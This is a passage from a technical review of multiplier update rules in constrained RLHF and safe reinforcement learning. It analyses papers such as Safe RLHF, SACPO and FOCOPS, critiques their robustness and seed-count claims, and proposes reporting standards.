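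When the KL weight β is 0.1, setting the multiplier λ 10 percent too low makes 85 percent of the responses harmful instead of 20 percent. When β is 1, the same error makes 28 percent harmful. The KL weight therefore affects how precisely λ must be set, although papers usually introduce it for a different purpose.

The KL penalty also helps with convergence. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) aims to give a guarantee for the final policy, not just for an average over training. In its simplest form, an optimistic update replaces the violation g with twice the current violation minus the previous one. Over a run, these updates add up to the usual running sum plus η times the latest violation, apart from a constant. This is the PID update with K_P equal to K_I and no derivative term.

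### The settings in Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it in three rounds.

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial multiplier λ0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multiplier step size η | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Budget for the mean cost score | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| KL weight β | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Cap on λ | None listed | None listed | None listed |

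The multiplier update works on the logarithm of λ:

ln λ ← ln λ + ηλg,

where g is a moving average of the cost scores minus the budget. As in other log-space updates, a large multiplier moves much faster than a small one. Suppose λ starts at 1, η is 0.04 and the mean score stays 3 above the budget. λ passes 2 after 5 updates and 100 after 10. If the mean score stays 3 below the budget instead, λ takes 8 updates to halve and about 74 to reach 0.1. At the first round's η of 0.01, the fall to 0.1 takes about 300 updates.

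Each update needs a new batch of written responses, so a long correction takes a lot of computation. The rapid rise is also a reason to cap the multiplier, since a cost model with a shifted zero could keep the measured violation positive for many updates. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same update for models that take images as well as text.

Safe RLHF divides the training objective by 1 + λ, as Stooke and colleagues did for robots. On the robot tasks this left the best policy at each λ unchanged. Here it doesn't, because Dai and colleagues add half of the KL penalty to the reward and half to the cost. The objective becomes

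(R − λC)/(1 + λ) − (β/2) × KL divergence.

After multiplying through by 1 + λ, the weight of the KL penalty relative to reward is β(1 + λ)/2. With β = 0.1, this weight is 0.1 at λ = 1 and 0.5 at λ = 9. Raising the multiplier therefore penalises harm more and also keeps the model closer to its starting point.

Over the three rounds, the share of responses to the evaluation prompts that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.1 to 2.5 percent. This drop can't be attributed to the multiplier settings alone, because between rounds Dai and colleagues also changed the prompts, adding ones that had broken the previous model, and retrained both scoring models. They published no sweep of λ0, η or the budget, so the paper doesn't show whether 0.04 works better than 0.01 or how much the move from 0 to −3 mattered.

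### The comparison with fixed weights

Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF, which learns its multiplier, with training at seven fixed weights (0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100). They used GPT-4 to judge how often each trained model gave a more helpful or more harmless response than Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced improvements, but smaller ones than Safe RLHF.

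The sweep covers four orders of magnitude but has only two points in the range where the balance is reasonable. In the two-response example, doubling λ changes the model from nearly always responding harmfully to nearly always refusing, so a better fixed weight could lie between 1 and 2, or just outside that range.

The runs with extreme fixed weights may differ from Safe RLHF in a second way. If they kept the ordinary KL penalty, its weight relative to reward was β at every setting, whereas the Safe RLHF objective would make it about 50β at λ = 100. A model trained with a fixed weight of 100 could then drift much further from its starting point, which might explain part of its poor result. The comparison is fairer at a weight of 1, where the two penalties are equal.

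*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) applies the penalty only when the mean cost exceeds the budget. This makes a fixed weight easier to choose, because in theory any weight above λ* works, as with a fixed penalty when the budget is zero.

By contrast, *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) holds both of its multipliers fixed. The paper trains models to use corrected facts supplied in the prompt, and it starts from a constrained problem with two costs. Because the multipliers are fixed, changing the budgets would not change the trained model.

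### Thresholds on rewards

A constraint can also limit how high a language model scores on a reward model. Reward models only approximate human judgment, and beyond some point a higher score goes with worse text. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) calls this the proxy point and uses it as the constraint's threshold.

The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured word overlap with a reference reply (METEOR), and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other text-quality metrics in place of human judgment. To find each reward's proxy point, the score at which this average began to fall, they trained on one reward at a time. Because the two rewards are correlated, they then fitted a surface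 to the results and used its peak as a joint pair of thresholds, which worked better than the two separate thresholds.

The best method from Moskovitz and colleagues keeps the model as close as possible to its starting point while holding each reward exactly at its threshold. Exact targets require multipliers that can be negative, since a reward above its threshold has to count against the model. The method passes each stored multiplier through tanh, which keeps the resulting weight between −1 and 1. A version that requires only a minimum score uses a sigmoid instead, which keeps the weight between 0 and 1.

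A bounded weight can still respond slowly. With tanh, a stored value of 3 gives a weight of 0.995, and lowering the stored value by 1 reduces the weight only to 0.964. Moskovitz and colleagues saw weights stay high for too long after a constraint was met and found that low momentum in the multiplier's optimiser helped; they used 0.1. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented the method and replaced tanh with plain clipping to the same range. This keeps the stored value from exceeding 1, and lowering it by 1 from that maximum reduces the weight to 0.

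Moskovitz and colleagues also varied the thresholds, using five seeds. Thresholds 10 percent lower gave faster early progress but a lower final evaluation score. With thresholds 10 percent higher, training pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful, and the result was again worse. The thresholds need less precision than this suggests, because the intent score ranged only from roughly 0.44 to 0.50 in the runs that located its proxy point, and a 10 percent shift of about 0.05 covers most of that range.

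Moskovitz and colleagues used ten runs to find the thresholds. They also gave the fixed-weight baselines ten tuning runs, and the constrained method still did better. They then adjusted the thresholds within a single run, twice as long as usual, using a search that moves towards the pair of thresholds with the best evaluation score. This cut the total computation by about four-fifths and performed well, though some searches stopped at a local optimum. All of these methods need occasional access to the evaluation that the rewards are meant to approximate.

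### Two steps instead of a loop

The formula for the best policy at a fixed λ suggests a way to train without adjusting λ at all. Because exp((R − λC)/β) equals exp(R/β) × exp(−λC/β), a developer can apply the two factors one after the other. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, turn this into a method called SACPO:

1. Train the starting model for helpfulness, with a KL weight of β.
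2. Train the resulting model for safety, with a KL weight of β/λ that holds it near the model from step 1.

Each step can use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so neither needs a reward model, a cost model or PPO. In theory, the steps can run in either order and produce the same model as training on both goals together.

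In the two-response example with β = 1, the first step raises the odds of the harmful answer from 1:1 to about 20:1. The second step, with λ = 0.439, divides those odds by about 80, which brings them to 1:4. At those odds, 20 percent of answers are harmful, which is exactly the budget.

The designer still has to choose λ, which enters through β/λ. With λ = 1 in the same example, fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers would be harmful, far below what the budget allows. Neither step adjusts λ based on the measured violation, so to hit a particular budget the designer has to train at several values and test each model. This takes less compute than sweeping fixed weights in PPO, because only the second step has to be repeated.

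The theory assumes that some policy meets the safety threshold by some margin. Wachi and colleagues point out that such a policy is easy to find for a language model, because the model can refuse any request that might be unsafe. The two steps match joint training exactly only if each step finds its true optimum, and the equivalence holds only for the form of KL penalty used here. Wachi and colleagues report that SACPO made Alpaca-7B more helpful and more harmless than Safe RLHF did. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) avoids retraining the model and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates its response.

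### One price for each budget

Cost is easier to measure when it is the amount of computation a model uses. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents to finish tasks within a stated budget of tokens, tool calls or steps. The agent reads its total and remaining budget at every turn. Training mixes several budgets, and a single multiplier for all of them would let the agent exceed tight budgets and make up for it by using less of generous ones. Two of the study's eleven training objectives therefore learn a separate multiplier for each budget.

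The first, called Rate, subtracts a multiplier from the reward of every attempt that goes over budget. The multiplier is larger the more often the agent overspends at that budget. Because the task reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, a multiplier of 0.6 means that overspending increases expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than 60 percentage points. Lamb and colleagues cap the multiplier at 1, where a success over budget and a failure within budget both earn 0. With learned harm scores, there is no such obvious value for the cap.

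The second objective, Dual, combines a learned penalty with a penalty that grows with the size of the overspend, each limited to 0.5. The size penalty may matter because the training algorithm, a variant of GRPO, compares attempts only within a group. If every attempt in a group is over budget, the learned penalty is the same for all of them and cancels out, while the size penalty still favours the attempts that overspent least.

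Lamb and colleagues trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where agents write code to carry out everyday requests, and on BabyAI, a text-based grid world. Penalising overspending substantially raised the rate of success within budget compared with training on task success alone, and the gains extended to budgets that the agents had not seen in training. No objective was best on every measure:

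- Dual had the smallest average gap to the best method at each budget.
- A fixed S-shaped penalty on overspending most often had the highest success within budget at any single budget.
- A fixed reward of −1 for any overspend generally kept agents within budget most reliably.

Learning the multiplier gave the most consistent results across budgets, but fixed penalties worked better for particular goals. Lamb and colleagues used the same seed for every method within a setting, so small differences between the objectives could be due to chance.

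## Whether robustness claims hold across seeds and tasks

Papers on primal-dual training often call a method robust. The word can mean that results vary little when one setting changes, that the same setting works on many tasks, that repeated runs end with similar results, or that training recovers from a bad start. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others.

### Four claims and the experiments they need

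| Claim | Experiment | Results to report |
|---|---|---|
| Results are flat over a range of one setting | Train at widely spaced values, up to values that fail at both ends | Return and cost at every value |
| One setting works on many tasks | Choose the setting on some tasks and use it unchanged on others | The loss compared with tuning on each new task |
| Runs with different seeds end close together | Train many times with identical settings | The spread of final costs and the share of runs over budget |
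| Training recovers from a bad start | Start λ far from λ*, or start from an unsafe or motionless policy | Rounds until cost stays near the budget, and final return |

A useless method can look robust in some of these experiments. In the multi-agent runs from Zhang and colleagues, a dual step size η of 0.0000001 left λ close to its starting value. A sweep from that η down to a hundredth of it would look flat, because λ would hardly move in any run. Similarly, a robot that always stands still in a safe place has no spread in its results between seeds.

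Stooke and colleagues claim "hyperparameter robustness" for PID control. Their gain sweep shows that results change little over a range of K_I and partly supports the claim that one setting works on several tasks, but it has too few runs to measure the spread between seeds. *CSPO* tests recovery by sweeping starting values, but probably only from values below λ*.

### A temperature and a cap

*FOCOPS* is an algorithm whose published sensitivity test is easy to misread. In *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, the multiplier is called ν, and λ is a temperature. In each round, the algorithm works out an ideal new policy, which gives each action a probability proportional to

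old probability × exp((A_R − νA_C)/λ),

and then trains the network to imitate it. A low temperature concentrates probability on the actions with the highest A_R − νA_C, while a high one keeps the new policy close to the old one. The temperature stays fixed during training. The multiplier ν starts at 0 and follows the gradient update with η = 0.01, up to a cap ν_max.

The test covered ten temperatures between 0.1 and 5 and six caps, on six tasks where a simulated robot has to limit its speed. Scores are fractions of unconstrained PPO's scores, and the budget is about 0.5 on that scale. Performance averaged 7.4 percent lower at the other temperatures than at the best one, 1.5. Removing the cap lowered performance by 0.3 percent compared with the best cap, 2.

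The average loss depends on which temperatures the sweep contains. Seven of the ten temperatures lie between 1 and 4, where the average return was between 0.67 and 0.73. At 0.1 the average return was 0.53, a loss of 27 percent, and the return on Walker2d fell from 0.87 to 0.43. If the sweep had contained only 0.1, 0.5, 1.5 and 5, the average loss would have been about 18 percent. The data support a narrower claim, that average return changes little for temperatures between 1 and 3.

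The results appear to vary little across caps, although the rounded scores suggest a loss closer to 1 percent than 0.3 percent. A cap of 1 gave the highest average return, 0.74, so someone who looked only at return would choose it, but it achieved that return partly by exceeding the cost budget. Cost was 0.61 on HalfCheetah and 0.62 on Swimmer, about what one would expect from a cap below the optimal multiplier.

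PPO-Lagrangian was more sensitive in the same test. Its average return fell 17 percent, from 0.66 with a cap of 1 to 0.55 without a cap, and its return on HalfCheetah fell by a third. The paper nevertheless describes all the algorithms it tuned this way as "not especially sensitive" to the cap. None of these tests varied the multiplier's step size or starting value, so they don't show how robust FOCOPS is to either.

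The paper's results for PPO-Lagrangian on Humanoid also seem inconsistent. Its return was 471 ± 49 in the main comparison, but its score was 0.73 in the sensitivity test with the same cap of 1. FOCOPS had a return of 4,530 in the main comparison and a score of 0.87 in the sensitivity test, which implies sensitivity-test returns near 5,200 for unconstrained PPO and 3,800 for PPO-Lagrangian. Unless FOCOPS itself changed a lot between the two sets of runs, PPO-Lagrangian's returns differ by a factor of about eight. The paper uses the lower return as evidence that PPO-Lagrangian deteriorates on hard tasks.

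### PID against a tuned gradient update

In their work on Sauté RL, which replaces the reward with a fixed penalty once the budget is spent, Sootla and colleagues compared the gradient update for the multiplier with a PID update (K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.01). Both versions trained the policy with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO that limits how far each update can change the policy. With five seeds, they found no significant difference in performance, even after considerable tuning.

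The next table gives costs during training on two of their tasks. In Reacher, a robot arm has to avoid an unsafe region. In Point Goal, the Point robot has to reach a goal next to an unsafe region.

| Task and budget | Rule | Mean cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, 10 | No constraint | 18.2 | 19.1 | 19.4 |
| Reacher, 10 | Gradient | 6.4 | 12.4 | 14.9 |
| Reacher, 10 | PID | 5.7 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
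| Point Goal, 20 | No constraint | 16.2 | 52.0 | 55.1 |
| Point Goal, 20 | Gradient | 19.2 | 52.0 | 55.1 |
| Point Goal, 20 | PID | 18.2 | 52.0 | 59.8 |

The two rules can't be distinguished on Point Goal. Unconstrained TRPO already has an average cost of 16.2, so a budget of 20 has no effect on the average and the right multiplier is close to zero. Sootla and colleagues set the budget near the unconstrained cost because they wanted to limit the cost of each episode, which is stricter than limiting the average. The task suits that purpose because the mean cost is within budget while at least a tenth of episodes have a cost of 52 or more.

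On Reacher the constraint matters, and PID had lower costs in the worst episodes. Its returns also varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.13 compared with 0.44. But none of the Lagrangian methods converged on this task, so the comparison is between unfinished runs. Sootla and colleagues credit PID with more stable training. PID may therefore help on tasks with a binding average constraint, but five seeds may be too few to detect the benefit.

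On their double-pendulum task, Sootla and colleagues tried multiplier step sizes of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.05, along with other settings, and found nothing significantly better than the default of 0.05. That makes the default a reasonable choice, which is easily confused with showing that step size has little effect on results. To show the latter, they would have had to find that the other values were not much worse.

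### Fixed, gradient and PID multipliers on eight tasks

The March 2026 revision by Spoor and colleagues has the broadest direct comparison of update rules. Besides their sweep of fixed multipliers, they trained PPO with a fixed λ*, with the gradient update and with PID. They ran each method on eight tasks with two budgets per task and ten seeds, for a total of 480 runs. The table lists mean return, then the mean and standard deviation of cost, for the four velocity tasks.

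| Task and budget | Fixed λ* | Gradient | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 25 | 1,292 (6 ± 6) | 1,683 (25 ± 6) | 1,444 (27 ± 16) |
| Walker2d, 25 | 2,669 (3 ± 4) | 3,128 (23 ± 6) | 3,132 (30 ± 13) |
| HalfCheetah, 25 | 2,862 (5 ± 3) | 2,746 (22 ± 15) | 2,965 (17 ± 28) |
| Ant, 25 | −2,602 (1 ± 1) | 3,387 (28 ± 5) | 3,332 (19 ± 8) |
| Hopper, 400 | 1,980 (429 ± 199) | 1,683 (358 ± 35) | 1,713 (347 ± 45) |
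| Walker2d, 400 | 4,334 (410 ± 319) | 3,400 (382 ± 59) | 4,089 (418 ± 25) |
| HalfCheetah, 400 | 4,089 (284 ± 428) | 2,940 (315 ± 190) | 3,366 (387 ± 62) |
| Ant, 400 | 4,023 (506 ± 296) | 2,727 (323 ± 163) | 2,204 (377 ± 132) |

Spoor and colleagues define the best rule as the one with the highest return among those whose mean cost is within budget. By that measure, the gradient update is best in four of these eight cases, PID in three and the fixed multiplier in one. On the Goal task with a budget of 25, no rule qualifies because all three had a mean cost above 25.

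They conclude that the best rule depends on the task and the budget. Some of the changes in rank could be due to chance, though, because the ranking of three equally good rules would also vary between experiments. In the Hopper runs with a budget of 400, PID beat the gradient update by 31 points of return, but the standard error of that difference is about 67. Detecting a true difference of 31 points with 80 percent probability would take nearly 400 runs per rule, while detecting a 10 percent difference in return would take about 14.

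On HalfCheetah with a budget of 400, the fixed multiplier ranks first, with a mean cost of 284. The large spread across its runs suggests that they split between the two ends of the frontier. If so, about three in ten runs exceeded the budget by a wide margin.

#### One slow PID setting

The PID runs are weak evidence about PID control in general. Spoor and colleagues tested only one set of gains, K_P = 0.0001, K_I = 0.0001 and K_D = 0, which they list as a limitation. They call this the most common configuration in practice, but SafePO uses K_P = 0.1 and K_I = 0.01, as Sootla and colleagues did, and Stooke and colleagues used a K_P of 0.25 or 1 in their gain sweep.

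Those gains are in different units. Spoor and colleagues ran their experiments in OmniSafe, which uses raw episode costs, while Stooke and colleagues list a cost scaling of 1/10. In the scaled units, a K_P of 0.0001 becomes 0.001 if the scaling applies only to the violation, and 0.01 if it also applies to the costs that train the policy. Both values are at least 25 times smaller than 0.25. The conversion is rough because Spoor and colleagues also balance the reward and cost gradients, which changes how much one unit of λ affects the policy update.

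A K_P this small has almost no effect. Because K_P equals K_I, the proportional term adds only as much to λ as one more round of the same violation would add through the integral term. When the cost is 100 over budget, the proportional term adds 0.01 to λ, on tasks where the estimated λ* ranged from 0.07 to 7.95. The settings also smooth this term over roughly 20 rounds, so it responds late.

In effect, the PID runs used the plain gradient update with η = 0.0001. The runs labelled as gradient updates used η = 0.035, which OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian normally applies through Adam. If the cost stays 25 over budget, λ rises by about 0.035 per round with Adam, compared with 0.0025 in the PID runs. The comparison is therefore mostly between a fast multiplier and a slow one.

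On the Goal task with a budget of 10, PID finished at a mean cost of 27.47, nearly three times the budget. λ started at 1, and the estimated λ* is 4.67. With K_I = 0.0001, violations must add up to about 36,700 for λ to reach λ*, an average of 21 per round over all 1,750 rounds. Adam with η = 0.035 would take about 105 rounds to reach λ*.

The slow rise of λ can't be the whole explanation. A fixed λ of 2.31 gave a cost of 25.5 on this task, and PID should raise λ past 2.31 within 750 rounds if the violation stays at 17.5 or more. λ then has another 1,000 rounds to keep rising, so the final cost should have been lower. A few failed runs might have raised the mean, or the policy might respond differently to a changing λ than to a fixed one.

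#### Two versions of the study

Learned multipliers don't beat fixed ones at every budget. In the October 2025 version, which used a budget of 25, the gradient update matched the best fixed multiplier on Circle and Goal and beat it on Button and Push. In the revision's velocity runs with a budget of 25, the gradient update had a higher return than the fixed multiplier on three of four tasks. With a budget of 400, the fixed multiplier had the higher return on all four, though it was over budget on three.

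The first version also calls PID "highly sensitive to hyperparameter choices", but measuring sensitivity requires at least two sets of gains, and its table of settings lists only one, the same set as in the revision.

Differences between the versions are hard to attribute to a cause because many settings changed together:

| Setting | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting multiplier λ0 | 0.001 | 1 |
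| Hidden layers | Two of 64 units | Two of 512 units |
| Samples per gradient step | 64 | 1,024 |
| Passes over each batch | 40 | 20 |
| Balanced reward and cost gradients | No | Yes |

With the gains used here, the initial value λ0 alone could change the PID results. When the policy is 25 over budget, λ takes about 400 rounds to climb from 0.001 to 1, nearly a quarter of the run.

### What a mean cost hides

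On the Button task with a budget of 25, PID had a cost of 24.85 ± 8.39. The mean is within budget, so PID passes if only means are checked. But if the runs are roughly normally distributed, about 49 percent of them end over budget. Keeping 90 percent of runs under 25 would require a mean of about 14 (25 − 1.28 × 8.39, the same calculation as for the training margin on CarGoal1).

With ten seeds, the 95 percent confidence interval for the mean is about 19 to 31, so the true mean could be well over budget. The spread is also uncertain, so the required mean could be anywhere between 5 and 18.

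Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that a method with a good average can still produce runs that exceed the budget, and they ask whether users should train to a stricter limit.

The share of runs that go over budget depends on the shape of the cost distribution as well as its spread. PID's cost on HalfCheetah with a budget of 25 was 17 ± 28. If costs were normally distributed, 39 percent of runs would be over budget, but many would also have a negative cost, which is impossible. The same mean and spread could come from nine runs at about 8 and one at about 97, with only one run in ten over budget. Readers need the individual results to tell which case is closer to what happened.

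A single collapsed run can also reverse a ranking. On Ant with a budget of 400, PID's return was 2,204 ± 4,392, below the gradient update's 2,727. If one failed run caused all of PID's spread, the other nine had returns of about 3,600. PID would then be better than the gradient update in most runs and much worse in one.

Papers also use the ± sign for different things. Spoor and colleagues give standard deviations, while *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the mean. With ten seeds, the half-width of such an interval is only about 0.62 standard deviations. FOCOPS had a mean cost of 102.75 ± 1.08 on Ant, below the budget of 103.12. But that interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.7, so roughly four runs in ten would end slightly over budget.

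### How many seeds are enough

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, and the two average learning curves were clearly different.

For safety, the number of runs limits how rare a failure an experiment can rule out. The next table assumes independent runs.

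| Training runs | Chance of seeing no failure if 10% of runs fail | Upper 95% limit on the failure rate if no run fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 63% |
| 5 | 59% | 45% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% |
| 29 | 5% | 10% |

Three successful runs therefore don't rule out that the method fails more than half the time. More test episodes don't help, because they measure the reliability of one trained policy, not of the training process.

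*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) recommends reporting intervals instead of single numbers. It also recommends the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of results and averages the rest. The interquartile mean works well for return because one lucky or collapsed run has little influence on it, but it summarizes cost poorly. If three of ten runs have a cost of 930, dropping the two highest would remove most of the failures that a safety test is meant to find.

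### Tuning, baselines and selection

Even with many seeds, a comparison can favour the method that was tuned more. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, with a true mean return of 20 and a standard deviation of 3 between runs. A researcher who tries each with three seeds and reports the best mean will get about 23.2 on average. A baseline run once at its default settings will average 20. The apparent 16 percent gain comes entirely from selection, and it would disappear if the researcher retrained the chosen setting with new seeds.

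On the Safety Gym tasks, Sootla and colleagues searched over several settings for their own method, Sauté TRPO, but left TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO at their defaults. On Reacher, they tuned TRPO-Lagrangian and left Sauté TRPO at its defaults. The Reacher result is more convincing evidence for their method because the tuning there could only help the baseline.

Tuning each task separately also weakens the claim that one setting works on many tasks. On Reacher, Sootla and colleagues settled on a multiplier step size of 0.03 instead of the default 0.05, and a critic step size ten times the default. Each version of TRPO-Lagrangian may work well on its own tasks, but someone with a new task would have to repeat the search.

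*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* treats the cap more evenly, choosing the best of six values for FOCOPS and for both Lagrangian baselines. In a separate test of generalisation, however, it considers only the seeds that were within budget at the end of training, picks the best one for each algorithm, and runs that policy in ten newly seeded environments. On Walker2d, the selected FOCOPS policy had a return of 3,149, compared with an average of 2,486 over all ten training seeds. Selection probably accounts for much of the difference. The selected policies still exceeded the budget on Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid.

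Choosing the best moment within a run causes the same bias. In the first version of their paper, Spoor and colleagues planned to compare the gradient and PID updates by their peak performance during training, which favours the noisier method. For example, if two methods both average 20 but fluctuate with standard deviations of 1 and 3, the best of 50 independent measurements will be about 22 for the steadier method and 27 for the noisier one. The revision avoids this bias by averaging over the last 5 percent of training.

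Results for the same baseline can also differ between studies. Three studies trained PPO-Lagrangian on HalfCheetah with η = 0.035 and a budget of 25. The return was 3,025 at zero cost in Ji and colleagues' tables, 1,841 at a cost of 24.6 in *CSPO*, and 2,746 at a cost of 22.3 in Spoor and colleagues' runs. On Hopper, *CSPO* reports a return of 607 and Spoor and colleagues report 1,683. Spoor and colleagues trained 3.5 times as long as *CSPO*, started λ at 1 instead of 0.001, and balanced the gradients. A new method could look much better or only slightly better than PPO-Lagrangian, depending on which figure it is compared with.

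Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, describe such differences in experimental set-up as common in safe reinforcement learning. Their benchmark builds every algorithm on TRPO and uses the same network size and training procedure throughout, which makes it easier to attribute a difference in results to the safety method. The comparison can still be unfair in some respects, because a setting that suits one update rule may be far too slow for another, as the PID runs on the Goal task suggest.

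### What a convincing test would report

A test of an update rule for the multiplier should include at least the following:

- Every setting the researchers tried, for the new method and for the baselines, with the same number of tuning runs for each.
- A sweep whose values differ by a constant factor and extend until training fails at both ends, with return and cost at each value.
- Results with new seeds after the researchers have fixed the settings, on some tasks that played no part in the tuning.
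- The final return and cost of every run, and the share of runs over budget with a confidence interval.
- The path of λ in each run, which shows whether it settled, reached its cap or never moved far from its start.
- Runs that start with λ at zero and at several times λ*, with the number of rounds each needs to return to the budget.
- The units of cost, the batch size, the optimiser for λ and any normalisation, without which nobody can convert the settings to another task.

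Sootla and colleagues varied the penalty in Sauté TRPO from 0 to 100,000 on the double pendulum and reported the 5th percentile, mean and 95th percentile of return and cost at each of six penalty values. The 95th percentile of cost stayed just under the budget of 40 throughout, while mean return ranged from about 72 to 84. This is direct evidence that the penalty had little effect on safety on this one task, even in high-cost episodes.

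At least some research groups have enough computing power for these tests. Seven values of η with ten seeds on four tasks take 280 runs. Thirty new seeds on four further tasks take 120, and two bad starting values with ten seeds on four tasks take 80. The total is 480 runs per rule, the same number Spoor and colleagues used to compare three rules. At their 23 core-hours per run, that comes to about 11,000 core-hours, and testing a baseline equally thoroughly would double it. Their full study took about 57,000 core-hours.
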